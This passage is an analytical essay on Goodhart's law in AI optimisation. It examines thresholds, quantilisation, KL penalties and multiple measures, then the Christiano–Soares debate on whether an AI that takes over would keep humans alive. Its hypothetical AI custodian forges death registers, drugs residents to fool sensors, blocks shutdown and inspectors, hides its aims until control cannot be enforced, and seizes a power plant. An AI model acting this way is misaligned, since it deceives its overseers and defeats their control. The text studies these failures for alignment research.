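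In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) recommends using a measure to set a standard instead of maximising it. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a fixed target has less reason to steal a colleague's credit or pester customers than one whose pay rises with every sale. But people may still cheat to avoid falling short of the target.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, gives an example of a limit that may have backfired. After regulators limited the hours that airline crews may work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so crews may now be more overworked than before. A ceiling of ten deaths a year could become an allowance in the same way. If a cheap vaccine halved everyone's risk, the custodian could withdraw ten units of safety spending and still meet the target, in which case the vaccine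 would save nobody.

### How the pressure comes back

The overseer can observe deaths but not risk, so the target might be "no more than ten deaths a year". A custodian that spends 43 units can expect ten deaths a year, but if deaths are independent of each other, there will be more than ten in about 42 years out of 100. Spending more makes that less likely.

| Units spent on safety | Expected deaths a year | Chance of more than ten deaths |
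|---|---|---|
| 43 | 10 | 42% |
| 50 | 6.25 | 5.4% |
| 60 | 3.1 | 0.04% |
| 70 | 1.6 | about 1 in 1.2 million |
| 100 | 0.2 | less than 1 in 1,000 trillion |

A custodian built to maximise the chance of meeting the target spends all 100 units, as it did when it maximised survival. Any number of deaths below eleven meets the target, but the probability of meeting it can always rise a little. The custodian also has a reason to install more sensors, stop residents from climbing mountains and prevent anyone from switching it off, since a replacement might let an eleventh person die.

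Whether this happens depends on how the custodian treats the threshold. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on something good enough. A discussion under the post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* separates two versions of the idea. In one, the agent accepts any option whose expected result is above the threshold, so it may be indifferent between a guaranteed pass and a 90 per cent chance of one. In the other, the agent maximises a score that stops rising at the threshold, so it prefers the guarantee. One participant gave this preference as a reason a satisficer would not want to become a maximiser, but in the settlement it leads the custodian to use up the budget.

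The overseer could add a second threshold, for confidence. To be 99 per cent sure of no more than ten deaths, the custodian needs about 54 units, which leaves 46. But it may also doubt its 99 per cent estimate, and if it maximises its confidence in that estimate, the extra spending resumes. The extra spending stops only if the custodian accepts any plan it judges good enough and doesn't maximise anything at any level.

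Such a custodian is hard to predict, because thousands of plans may be good enough and the threshold doesn't determine which one it chooses. Another comment in the same discussion points out that building a maximising helper to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to meet a threshold. The helper may carry on unsupervised after the custodian's threshold is met.

A threshold therefore reduces extremal Goodhart, provided that it is set within the range people have tested and the custodian doesn't keep trying to become more certain that it has met it. A threshold also reduces regressional Goodhart. When the overseer picked the best of twelve air-handling designs by register count, the winner's recorded advantage was about 11.5 people larger than its real advantage. If the overseer had picked at random among the designs with above-average counts, the exaggeration would have been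 about 5.6 people, though the real gain would also have halved.

A threshold does nothing to reduce causal or adversarial failures. A drug that slows every heart to 65 beats a minute meets a threshold for pulse without making anyone healthier. At Newark Beth Israel, the yes-or-no test was whether a patient was alive after one year, so the team knew exactly how long Darryl Young had to live to be counted as a survivor.

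### Choosing at random among ordinary plans

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to decide among plans that are good enough. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), calls the method quantilisation. It starts from a distribution γ of ordinary actions, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. The system ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative weights in γ.

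The attraction is a guarantee about harms that nobody thought to include in the score. Discarding everything outside the best fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, and is never negative, then

expected cost = Σ p(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

where p(a) is the chance that the system picks a. The sum on the right is the expected cost of letting ordinary behaviour decide.

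Suppose human managers are equally likely to draw up any of a million plans for the settlement's next year, and two of those plans would kill all 10,000 residents in a way the score doesn't register. Picking a plan at random would cause 0.02 deaths on average. With q at 0.01, the custodian picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring plans. In the worst case, both fatal plans are among them, so the custodian has a one in 5,000 chance of picking a fatal plan. The expected number of deaths is then two, a hundred times as many as when picking from all the plans. A maximiser always picks the top-scoring plan, so if that plan is fatal, everybody dies.

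MIRI reports that quantilisation is optimal among strategies that keep costs low in this sense. It may also avoid the problem of the maximising helper. Handing control to a powerful new machine would satisfy a threshold, but if human managers hardly ever do that, it has very low weight under γ and the system will rarely choose it.

The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary behaviour it is based on. If 1 per cent of managers' plans involve leaving dead residents on the register, and those plans score highest, then every plan in the top 1 per cent involves a false register. The guarantee also doesn't protect against honest mistakes that are common in a profession. In the 1980s, a system that copied the tenth of treatments for extra heartbeats that scored best on heart recordings might well have chosen the drugs that turned out to kill patients.

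MIRI also says that ordinary quantilisers behave badly when they choose repeatedly. A takeover of the power plant might require ten steps in ten successive weeks, each of which a human manager would take about one week in ten. If managers decided each week independently, they would complete the whole sequence about once in ten billion attempts. But if each step makes up the best-scoring tenth of that week's options, a custodian that quantilises every week with q at 0.1 takes all ten steps. Choosing one plan for the whole ten weeks restores the tenfold limit, but the custodian then can't respond to anything the plan didn't foresee.

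Nobody has a reliable distribution of sensible ways to run a sealed settlement, and copying ordinary managers helps little in an emergency none of them could have handled. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a community site, describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

### Penalising unusual behaviour

Developers of language models already use a looser limit of this type. When they train a model to score well with a reward model, they often penalise it for departing from its earlier behaviour. Training then tries to maximise

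average score − β × D(π, π₀)

where π is how the model behaves after training and π₀ is how it behaved before. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model that stays close to familiar behaviour also stays in the range where its score is accurate.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail when the score has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. For any average score and any limit on divergence, some way of behaving achieves that score within that limit. It consists of behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally doing something with an enormous score.

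Suppose the probability of an error above t is t^(−2.5). The custodian behaves as usual except that, with probability 10/t, it takes an action whose error is above t. For large t, its average score rises by at least about 10 points. With t at 1,000, the divergence is about 0.12. With t at a million, it is about 0.0002, so the penalty is almost zero. If the errors instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the divergence would be about 10 for both values of t.

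The paper's title uses "catastrophic" in a technical sense, to mean that the optimised system does no better by the true goal than the original one did, however high its score. If the rare action is a glitch that makes a wristband send a huge reading, the overseer has lost only the hoped-for improvement. But the rare action may also be dangerous. The penalty limits only the average difference in behaviour, so in the example with t at a million, actions with such errors become ten billion times as likely as before. Quantilisation limits the increase for every action, and with q at 0.01 no action becomes more than a hundred times as likely.

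Penalties do work under other conditions. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the goal's value without limit. They also examined two openly available reward models of modest size, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text with extremely high scores found little. Using the best text it found 1 per cent of the time would have added 13.35 units of divergence and gained about 0.02 points. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and newer reward models may behave differently.

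Light tails do not by themselves ensure that the goal keeps rising with the threshold. Kwa and colleagues imagine a goal that follows a normal distribution, with errors only in options within one standard deviation of the average. Each error is as likely to be positive as negative, so the measure is right on average at every level of the goal. As the threshold rises, nearly all the options that pass are middling ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the goal's average among the options that pass eventually settles at zero, the average for all options. It should settle about one standard deviation higher, because the best of the middling options need the smallest errors to pass, but the goal still stops rising.

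A headcount of the present residents can't exceed 10,000, and this limit rules out gigantic errors. But capping a score that has no natural limit can do harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program that ignores huge losses because its designers capped the reward. If an overseer scored every disaster with more than 100 deaths as if it had 100, then once a disaster had killed 100 residents, the custodian would have no reason to save the other 9,900.

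Capping only the average score is worse, and can fail even when combined with a penalty for unusual behaviour. The system then earns no more credit once its average is high enough, but when errors are heavy-tailed, it incurs the smallest penalty by reaching that average through rare, gigantic scores.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. Training never produces exactly the behaviour that the objective rewards, and the objective never captures exactly what the developers want. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can distinguish them from gaps that become disastrous under further optimisation. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't tell an overseer where to set the limit, because choosing β or q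 requires the same missing knowledge. They also claim that the worst form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default, but this is a judgement, because the proofs behind that form cover only particular patterns of error.

Limits on optimisation work best against extremal Goodhart, because they keep the custodian near familiar behaviour, although heavy-tailed errors can defeat a penalty. Regressional errors shrink as q grows and selection weakens. Causal errors remain whenever ordinary practice already contains them. A quantiliser is unlikely to adopt a strange plot that an adversary adds to its options, but this protects the overseer only if the custodian follows the rule. A custodian with its own aims could behave ordinarily until nobody could enforce the limit.

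### When a second measure helps

With one register per settlement, picking the top-ranked of the twelve air-handling designs kept 11 or 12 more people alive than a typical design. Suppose two clerks keep separate registers in each settlement, with independent errors of the same size, and the overseer ranks the designs by the average of the two. The real gain rises to about 13 people, out of the 16 that perfect records would allow. If the second clerk copies the first, the gain stays at 11 or 12.

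For a single resident, independent checks are more effective. The measure that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the dead as alive would make about five such mistakes among 100 dead residents. Two independent checks of that quality would both be wrong about only one dead resident in 400. However, about 197 of the 9,900 living residents would fail at least one check, instead of 99 with a single check, and somebody would have to visit them.

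A second measure can also expose a causal failure if it lies on a different causal path. When the custodian adds a fever-reducing drug to breakfast, the wristbands show normal temperatures, but a laboratory test for infection still comes back positive. A second thermometer wouldn't help, because the drug would lower its reading too. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies might be key to weakening Goodhart's law, but they leave the rules for combining them to future work.

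Manheim warns that extra measures are little use if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat on the tests. In the settlement, the register, the wristbands and the survey all send their data through systems that the custodian may control. If it had a 10 per cent chance of falsifying each measure, independently of the others, it would have a 0.1 per cent chance of falsifying all three. If there were also a 5 per cent chance that it controlled a shared network and could falsify all three that way, the combined chance would be about 5.1 per cent. A fourth measure on the same network would reduce that only to about 5.0 per cent.

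A better fourth measure would be an inspection by someone the custodian cannot direct. If 100 of the 10,000 names on the register belong to dead people, a visitor who asks to see 300 residents chosen at random from it has about a 95 per cent chance of discovering at least one of them. Manheim lists secrecy and randomisation among the defences against gaming, but notes that secrecy wears off as people work out what the evaluator looks at. The custodian also controls the doors and could keep the visitor out.

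### An average or a pass on every measure

The overseer still has to turn several figures into one decision. The simplest way is to put them on a common scale and average them. In the table, the register figure is the share of the 10,000 names still listed, the wristband figure is the share of residents with normal readings, and a survey average of 6 counts as 60 per cent. The three figures must average at least 80 per cent to pass. The alternative rule requires at least 99 per cent on the register, 95 per cent on the wristbands and 50 per cent on the survey.

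| Week | Register | Wristbands | Survey | Average | Every measure must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 60% | 87%, passes | passes |
| 3,000 dead but still listed, survivors drugged | 100% | 70% | 90% | 87%, passes | fails |
| Healthy residents in mourning | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80%, passes | fails |
| Everyone sealed in and kept on heroin | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100%, passes | passes |

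The average treats the first two weeks as equally good. Raising the survey score from 6 to 9 with a drug makes up for 3,000 missing pulses, and a custodian under pressure to raise the average will look for the easiest such exchange. The stricter rule forbids this because a surplus on one measure cannot offset a shortfall on another. Manheim gives a related reason to keep measures separate, which is that a combined figure can rank regions misleadingly when their mixes of people differ.

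The average handles ordinary noise better because independent errors partly cancel out, whereas they accumulate under the stricter rule that all three measures must pass. If each measure passes 95 per cent of safe weeks and their errors are independent, all three pass in only about 86 per cent, so about one safe week in seven sets off an alarm. The rule would also be cruel if the clerk applied it to individuals. Someone who is conscious but unable to respond would fail the survey, and someone with a steady-flow heart pump might fail the wristband test. It is better to treat a failed measure as a reason to send a visitor than as proof of death.

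Requiring every measure to pass is itself a threshold, so it doesn't determine how spare resources are used, and an optimiser can still use them to become more certain that it has passed. Combining measures with separate errors reduces regressional Goodhart, and combining measures on separate causal paths catches many causal failures. Extremal failures remain possible when one extreme state satisfies every measure, as in the example of the residents on heroin. Against an adversary, a second measure helps only if the adversary cannot influence it.

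## Does the fragility-of-value argument apply to survival alone?

Thresholds, limits on optimisation and second measures can only keep a system close to a goal the overseer has already chosen. The fragility-of-value argument is about which goal to choose. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by almost the right values could still be worth almost nothing. He was writing about human value as a whole, so it isn't obvious what his argument implies for someone who asks only that people stay alive.

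### Three premises

The argument needs three premises:

- Human value has many separate dimensions, such as novelty, conscious experience and contact with real people and events.
- For more than one of these dimensions, losing it alone can make the outcome nearly worthless, however well the others are served.
- A powerful optimiser will not add a value it was never given, and once it controls the future, nobody else can add it either.

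The best-known example is boredom. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly every human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find the best experience and replay it forever. In another example, a mind constantly feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but has done neither. In a third, it makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last mind is possible.

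Someone might reply that boredom is useful, so any successful mind would develop it. Yudkowsky's answer is that usefulness only justifies as much variety as it takes to find something good. Suppose a planner arranges a resident's next 5,200 weeks, which is about a century. Each new kind of week is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1 for enjoyment, and a repeated week is as enjoyable as it was the first time. If the planner tries k kinds of week and then repeats the best one, the expected total is

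k/2 + (5,200 − k) × k/(k + 1)

This is highest when k is about 100. The resident gets two years of variety and then 98 years of the same week.

The third premise follows from how an optimiser makes decisions. A system without boredom would use its existing values to evaluate any proposal to add boredom, and by those values the change would only make things worse.

The second premise is easier to dispute. *Better Futures*, a 2025 series by the philosopher William MacAskill, written partly with Fin Moorhouse, makes a similar point by treating the value of the future as the product of many factors, so that a single zero makes the whole product zero. If five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, their average is above 0.5 half the time, but their product is above 0.5 only about once in 1,300 times. People who think the values of the good things in life add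 up, so that more of one can make up for less of another, therefore have much less reason to accept the second premise than people who think those values multiply.

### What a survival target escapes

A target of survival alone escapes the second premise because it has only one dimension, so there are no others to leave out. If the custodian gives all 10,000 residents the same pleasant week for ever, it fails by most people's values but succeeds completely at keeping them alive. An overseer who sets this target has to accept that outcome as a success. There are fewer ways to make a mistake in specifying survival than in fully describing human value, but meeting a survival target also guarantees much less.

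The fragility argument still partly applies to survival, because a usable definition of survival has several parts, and leaving out any one of them can ruin the result. A definition that doesn't mention the brain, for example, would count brain-dead bodies on ventilators as survivors. The third premise applies here too. A capable custodian may understand that the overseer meant to include the brain, but if its goal is the definition as written, it has no reason to act on that knowledge. Still, a definition with four or five parts is far easier to get right than a specification of everything humans value.

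MacAskill separates two ways of improving the long-term future. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if we do avoid it, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. He thinks the first is probably above 80 per cent and the second below 10 per cent. At exactly 80 and 10 per cent, raising Surviving to 100 per cent would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Raising Flourishing to 100 per cent instead would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, 36 times as much. Flourishing may be much harder to improve, however, so MacAskill does not conclude that it should come first.

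MacAskill's "Surviving" requires humanity not only to stay alive but also to avoid permanent disempowerment, meaning the lasting loss of control over its own future. Residents of a settlement who were sealed in concrete and kept on heroin would be alive, but humanity there would not have survived in his sense. A survival target could therefore be fully met without securing even the first of his two aims.

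"Flourishing" is even more demanding. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace on an unspoilt Earth and beyond. They argue that even this world might lose most of its potential value, for instance by mistreating digital minds or staying small when it could have filled a galaxy.

These judgements depend on how MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value. They define the best future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and early extinction is better than getting the other for certain. Few of the 10,000 residents would want the overseer to risk their lives this way to improve on a happy settlement. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that calling a gamble better does not mean anyone ought to take it. Someone who mainly wants the people now alive to go on living can reasonably care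 much more about survival than the factor of 36 implies.

The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts a future between these extremes, in which AIs will probably keep humanity alive and comfortable but take nearly all the resources of the reachable universe for themselves. This prediction depends on AIs caring at least slightly about human welfare. Christiano and Soares had already debated whether such slight concern is likely and whether it would be enough.

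### How little concern would be enough?

Nate Soares's 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* warned against assuming that AIs will naturally come to value other beings' interests. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments. They were discussing an AI that had taken over and was pursuing its own aim, not one told to keep people alive. But the exchange also matters for survival targets, because if even a tiny, accidental concern for people would keep them alive, then survival must be fairly easy to specify.

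Christiano was interested in whether a mind cares about the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, meaning beings that want things but have little power to get them. He called such caring "kindness". Soares called it "pseudokindness" because the ordinary word has too many other associations.

Humans are the only intelligent minds we have observed, and Christiano estimated that they collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. He found it odd to be confident that AIs would care a million times less than that. Developers train AIs to imitate people and to behave in ways people like, which might produce some kindness, much as accidents of evolution did in humans. He also thought a trait that uses so few resources would face hardly any selection pressure. But he accepted that training a system for long enough in situations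 where kindness is a serious handicap would remove the kindness.

Even the tiny shares under discussion would contain far more stars than the one people currently depend on, because the total is so large. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion. If each has a hundred billion stars, one trillionth of the total is 400 million stars.

However, someone who could easily give something away doesn't always do so. A commenter under that essay compared the sunlight Earth needs to a couple of dollars of a billionaire's wealth, and noted that billionaires don't give you those dollars. The essay's defenders replied that people do pay to preserve endangered species and historic objects. Humanity would be a single, conspicuous case for an AI, whereas billionaires face countless requests.

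Sparing Earth may lose an AI more through delay than through the material it gives up. One participant in the 2023 thread estimated that it would delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month, and Christiano thought this roughly right. For a patient system, that is a tiny loss. But if a system loses 10 per cent of everything it values with each year of delay, it loses about 0.9 per cent in a month, which is nearly nine billion times as much as a trillionth. An impatient system would need to care about people much more to spare the planet, although it might move them elsewhere or freeze them instead.

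Another participant argued that human wishes are complicated, but that the wish not to die, or at least not to die out as a species, is simple and deeply rooted. Almost any method of working out what people want should therefore detect it, provided that the AI cares about their wishes at all. The same participant noted that humans go to some trouble to protect endangered species while doing almost nothing for individual animals. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because protecting a species serves the first of the three goals, that some humans exist, but not the second, that the people now alive go on living.

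Christiano objected to the claim that an AI that took over would care so little whether people survived that it would use them as raw material. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, because even a system with a little kindness might kill them in a war for control, fail to coordinate with other AIs to save them, or have some stronger preference that conflicted with their survival.

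### Many ways to care

Soares agreed that spending a trillionth of the universe's resources on people's preferences, in precisely the right way, would give people now alive a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that an AI would care in the right way. A system might grant every wish and let all but the most careful people destroy themselves. It might read a baby's wishes literally and never let the baby grow up. He thought there were such varied ways of "satisfying preferences" that most would leave people badly off, and he guessed that people would usually end up dead.

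He also doubted that humans are an example of what Christiano had in mind. He thought that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would be tempted to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted, because we would prefer aliens who understood friendship. Another participant in the thread hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not mind a future without chickens. An AI with a human sort of kindness might have the same attitude to us.

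Yudkowsky and Soares argue that giving an AI some human values is very different from giving it all of them at a low weight. They make this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Even a low weight does not guarantee a small share. Suppose a system divides R units of resources between people, who get x, and everything else it wants, and gives people a weight w of one millionth. If each extra unit is worth less than the one before, its score might be

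w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(R − x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best choice is then x = wR, so people get a millionth of everything. But if every unit is worth the same, the score is wx + (1 − w)(R − x), and the best choice is to give people nothing. Christiano's hope therefore requires something like diminishing returns, or a system made up of many separate preferences that each get a share.

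Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about what the AI gives weight to. They don't expect an AI to pick up every preference it encounters, but they suppose for the sake of argument that one does, and that it ends up with a small preference for free people getting what they want. Its other preferences would still interfere with that one. People who love nature might remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they had the technology. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them first.

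This objection turns Christiano's argument about resources against him. If a faint wish to keep people alive may be enough because doing so takes few of a very capable system's resources, then a faint wish to alter them may be enough for the same reason. A participant in the 2023 thread made a similar point about cruelty. If an AI might have a trillionth of concern for weak agents, it might also have a trillionth of a taste for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano answered that he had set spite aside from the start. He found it quite plausible that an AI would care about what happens to people in ways that conflict with their own preferences.

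Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways in which caring could go wrong:

- The AI grants any wish within a budget, and humanity ends when somebody wishes for it.
- It keeps people apart so they can't kill each other, and most of them ruin their minds or lives with careless wishes.
- It builds a small world that satisfies people's desires for spite and revenge along with their better ones.
- It governs for ever by the values of the 2020s.
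- It lets humanity develop, but steers the changes towards its own strange preferences.
- It counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.
- It digitises everyone's brain and leaves the copies to themselves, until the first to master the simulation becomes a permanent dictator.

They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and expect that the real outcome would be stranger, if anything like this happened at all. Only the first clearly leaves nobody alive. In the next four, people live on in conditions that few would choose. What happens to humans in the sixth is unclear, and the seventh depends on whether a digital copy counts as survival. The list is therefore good evidence that vague concern is a poor way to get a flourishing future, but much weaker evidence that it would fail to keep people alive.

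By the end of the 2023 exchange, Soares said it had shifted him somewhat towards thinking that a random unfriendly AI would keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them. He thought the argument supported this to a threshold of at least one in 1,000, and wasn't sure where he would end up. He was also "somewhat persuaded" that it could be misleading to predict universal death without mentioning that an AI might store people's brains and run them later. The 2025 text goes no further, and its best guess is still that the hope of a small but pleasant share is an illusion.

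### How natural is the concept?

Soares suggested that he and Christiano might disagree about how natural it is to care about others as humans do. He could imagine many minds ending up with a drive to grant wishes within a budget, but he was much more sceptical that they would end up doing right by people in an intuitively reasonable way. Christiano thought it was misleading to describe doing right by people as a rare and precise form of caring.

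Survival looks more natural than either. The more natural a concept is, the more likely different minds are to learn nearly the same version of it, which reduces regressional error. An AI and its overseer would probably agree about nearly all of the 10,000 residents and disagree only about cases like Adriana Smith's. That discrepancy would be small, provided the AI does not produce many such cases.

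Oliver Habryka, another participant in the thread, raised what amounts to an extremal Goodhart objection. He expected concepts such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" to stop making sense once a far more intelligent mind had thought them through. People once thought it important to respect the gods and the spirits that made plants grow. Most people who dropped this concern did so because they came to believe that those words didn't refer to anything, not because they had become harsher. An AI might come to regard today's humans in the same way.

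Ryan Greenblatt replied that even after long reflection, most humans or aliens would want to preserve existing beings who preferred to go on living. Another commenter argued that a mind with some kindness would not choose a process of reflection that it could predict would horrify it. Habryka answered that the process could horrify him without horrifying the AI. "Being alive" is probably more robust than "preference" because it is tied more closely to physical facts about bodies, but copies and uploads would raise the same problem for it.

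A natural concept offers little protection against causal failures, because a system can understand survival and still value only the signs of it. Christiano's hope rests partly on training AIs to do what people like, but a chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate the users who rewarded it for doing so. A natural concept offers no protection against an adversary either. A custodian that wants the power plant may know exactly what "alive" means, and that knowledge will make the register it forges more convincing.

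### Would anyone ask the residents?

Christiano argued that if you try to help some creatures and they hate what you are doing, the normal response is to try something else. He accepted that some utilitarians might "help" people in ways the recipients considered as bad as murder. But most people would ask the recipients, learn that they did not want to die, and leave them alive. Respect for other people's choices is enough for this, without any theory of what they would want if they were wiser.

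Asking people what they want is very effective against ordinary errors. If the custodian misjudges what the residents would accept, honestly asking them about concrete coffins will correct the mistake. The question is especially simple for survival, since most people know whether they want to be killed.

Asking residents for consent works less well against Soares's worry about a long series of small changes, each of which people accept. Suppose each change preserves 99 per cent of what remains of the things a resident values today, and the resident agrees because the loss is so small. After a hundred changes, about 37 per cent remains. This is an extremal failure because consent is a good guide to small and familiar changes, but as the changes build up, the overseer learns less from each answer about what the original resident wanted.

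A causal failure is possible even in a single step, because asking the residents is another survey, and drugs or persuasion can change the answers. Recording the residents' wishes in advance would help with both problems. An adversarial custodian could avoid asking or invent the replies.

One participant in the thread suggested that a helper worried about misunderstanding aliens can always leave them alone. Vladimir Nesov similarly proposed strict non-intervention as a first approximation of pseudokindness. This would avoid most of the harmful kinds of caring, because the helper would not grant wishes or edit anyone. But it keeps people alive only if they can live without help. In the sealed settlement, a custodian that left the residents alone would stop running the air supply.

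### Do altered people count?

Christiano and Soares were both talking about humans who exist now, but "some humans exist" is a much looser requirement. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values symmetry and, by an unlikely coincidence, finds human bodies especially symmetrical. The AI would still have no reason to keep the present population, because it could clone the most symmetrical person alive, engineer better versions and store them using few resources.

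They use chickens as a comparison. Farmers who mainly wanted eggs kept hens in miserable conditions because that was the cheapest way to produce eggs. Breeders who wanted more meat produced birds with breasts so heavy that some cannot walk.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* replies to this kind of comparison by arguing that farm animals suffer because people have a use for them, whereas a superintelligent AI would have no use for humans and so no reason to exploit them. This is a good reply if the AI is indifferent or slightly kind. It does not apply to a custodian whose goal is a headcount, because that goal makes human bodies useful to the custodian, as hens are to an egg farmer.

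If altered people count, all four failures can occur. A custodian that breeds from the residents with the best predicted lifespans selects partly for errors in the predictions, which is regressional Goodhart. Pushing one trait much further, as breeders did with the chickens, could produce people who live for centuries but can no longer think or move, which would be extremal Goodhart. The custodian could also make people content by changing what they want, which raises the survey average without improving their lives by their earlier standards. And a custodian with its own aims could gradually replace the residents with people who would never object to its control of the power plant, and report a full headcount throughout.

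If the target requires the same people to survive, the custodian can't meet it with clones or newcomers. It could still edit the residents a little at a time, so the overseer would have to decide how much a person can change and still be the same person. The overseer could also require that people's lives be ones they would have accepted beforehand. That would rule out much of the editing, but the overseer would again face some of the difficulty of describing a good life, which they chose a survival target to avoid.

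Some people think the danger from altered humans is exaggerated. One participant in the 2023 thread accepted that an AI might prefer humans who were extremely optimised in some strange way, but was willing to bet that they would still be people in the ways that matter. This might reassure an overseer who wants somebody worth caring about to exist in a thousand years, but the custodian could still kill the current residents to make room for these new people. A defender of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* accepted in a comment under the essay that a very stingy superintelligence might let everyone now alive die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives.
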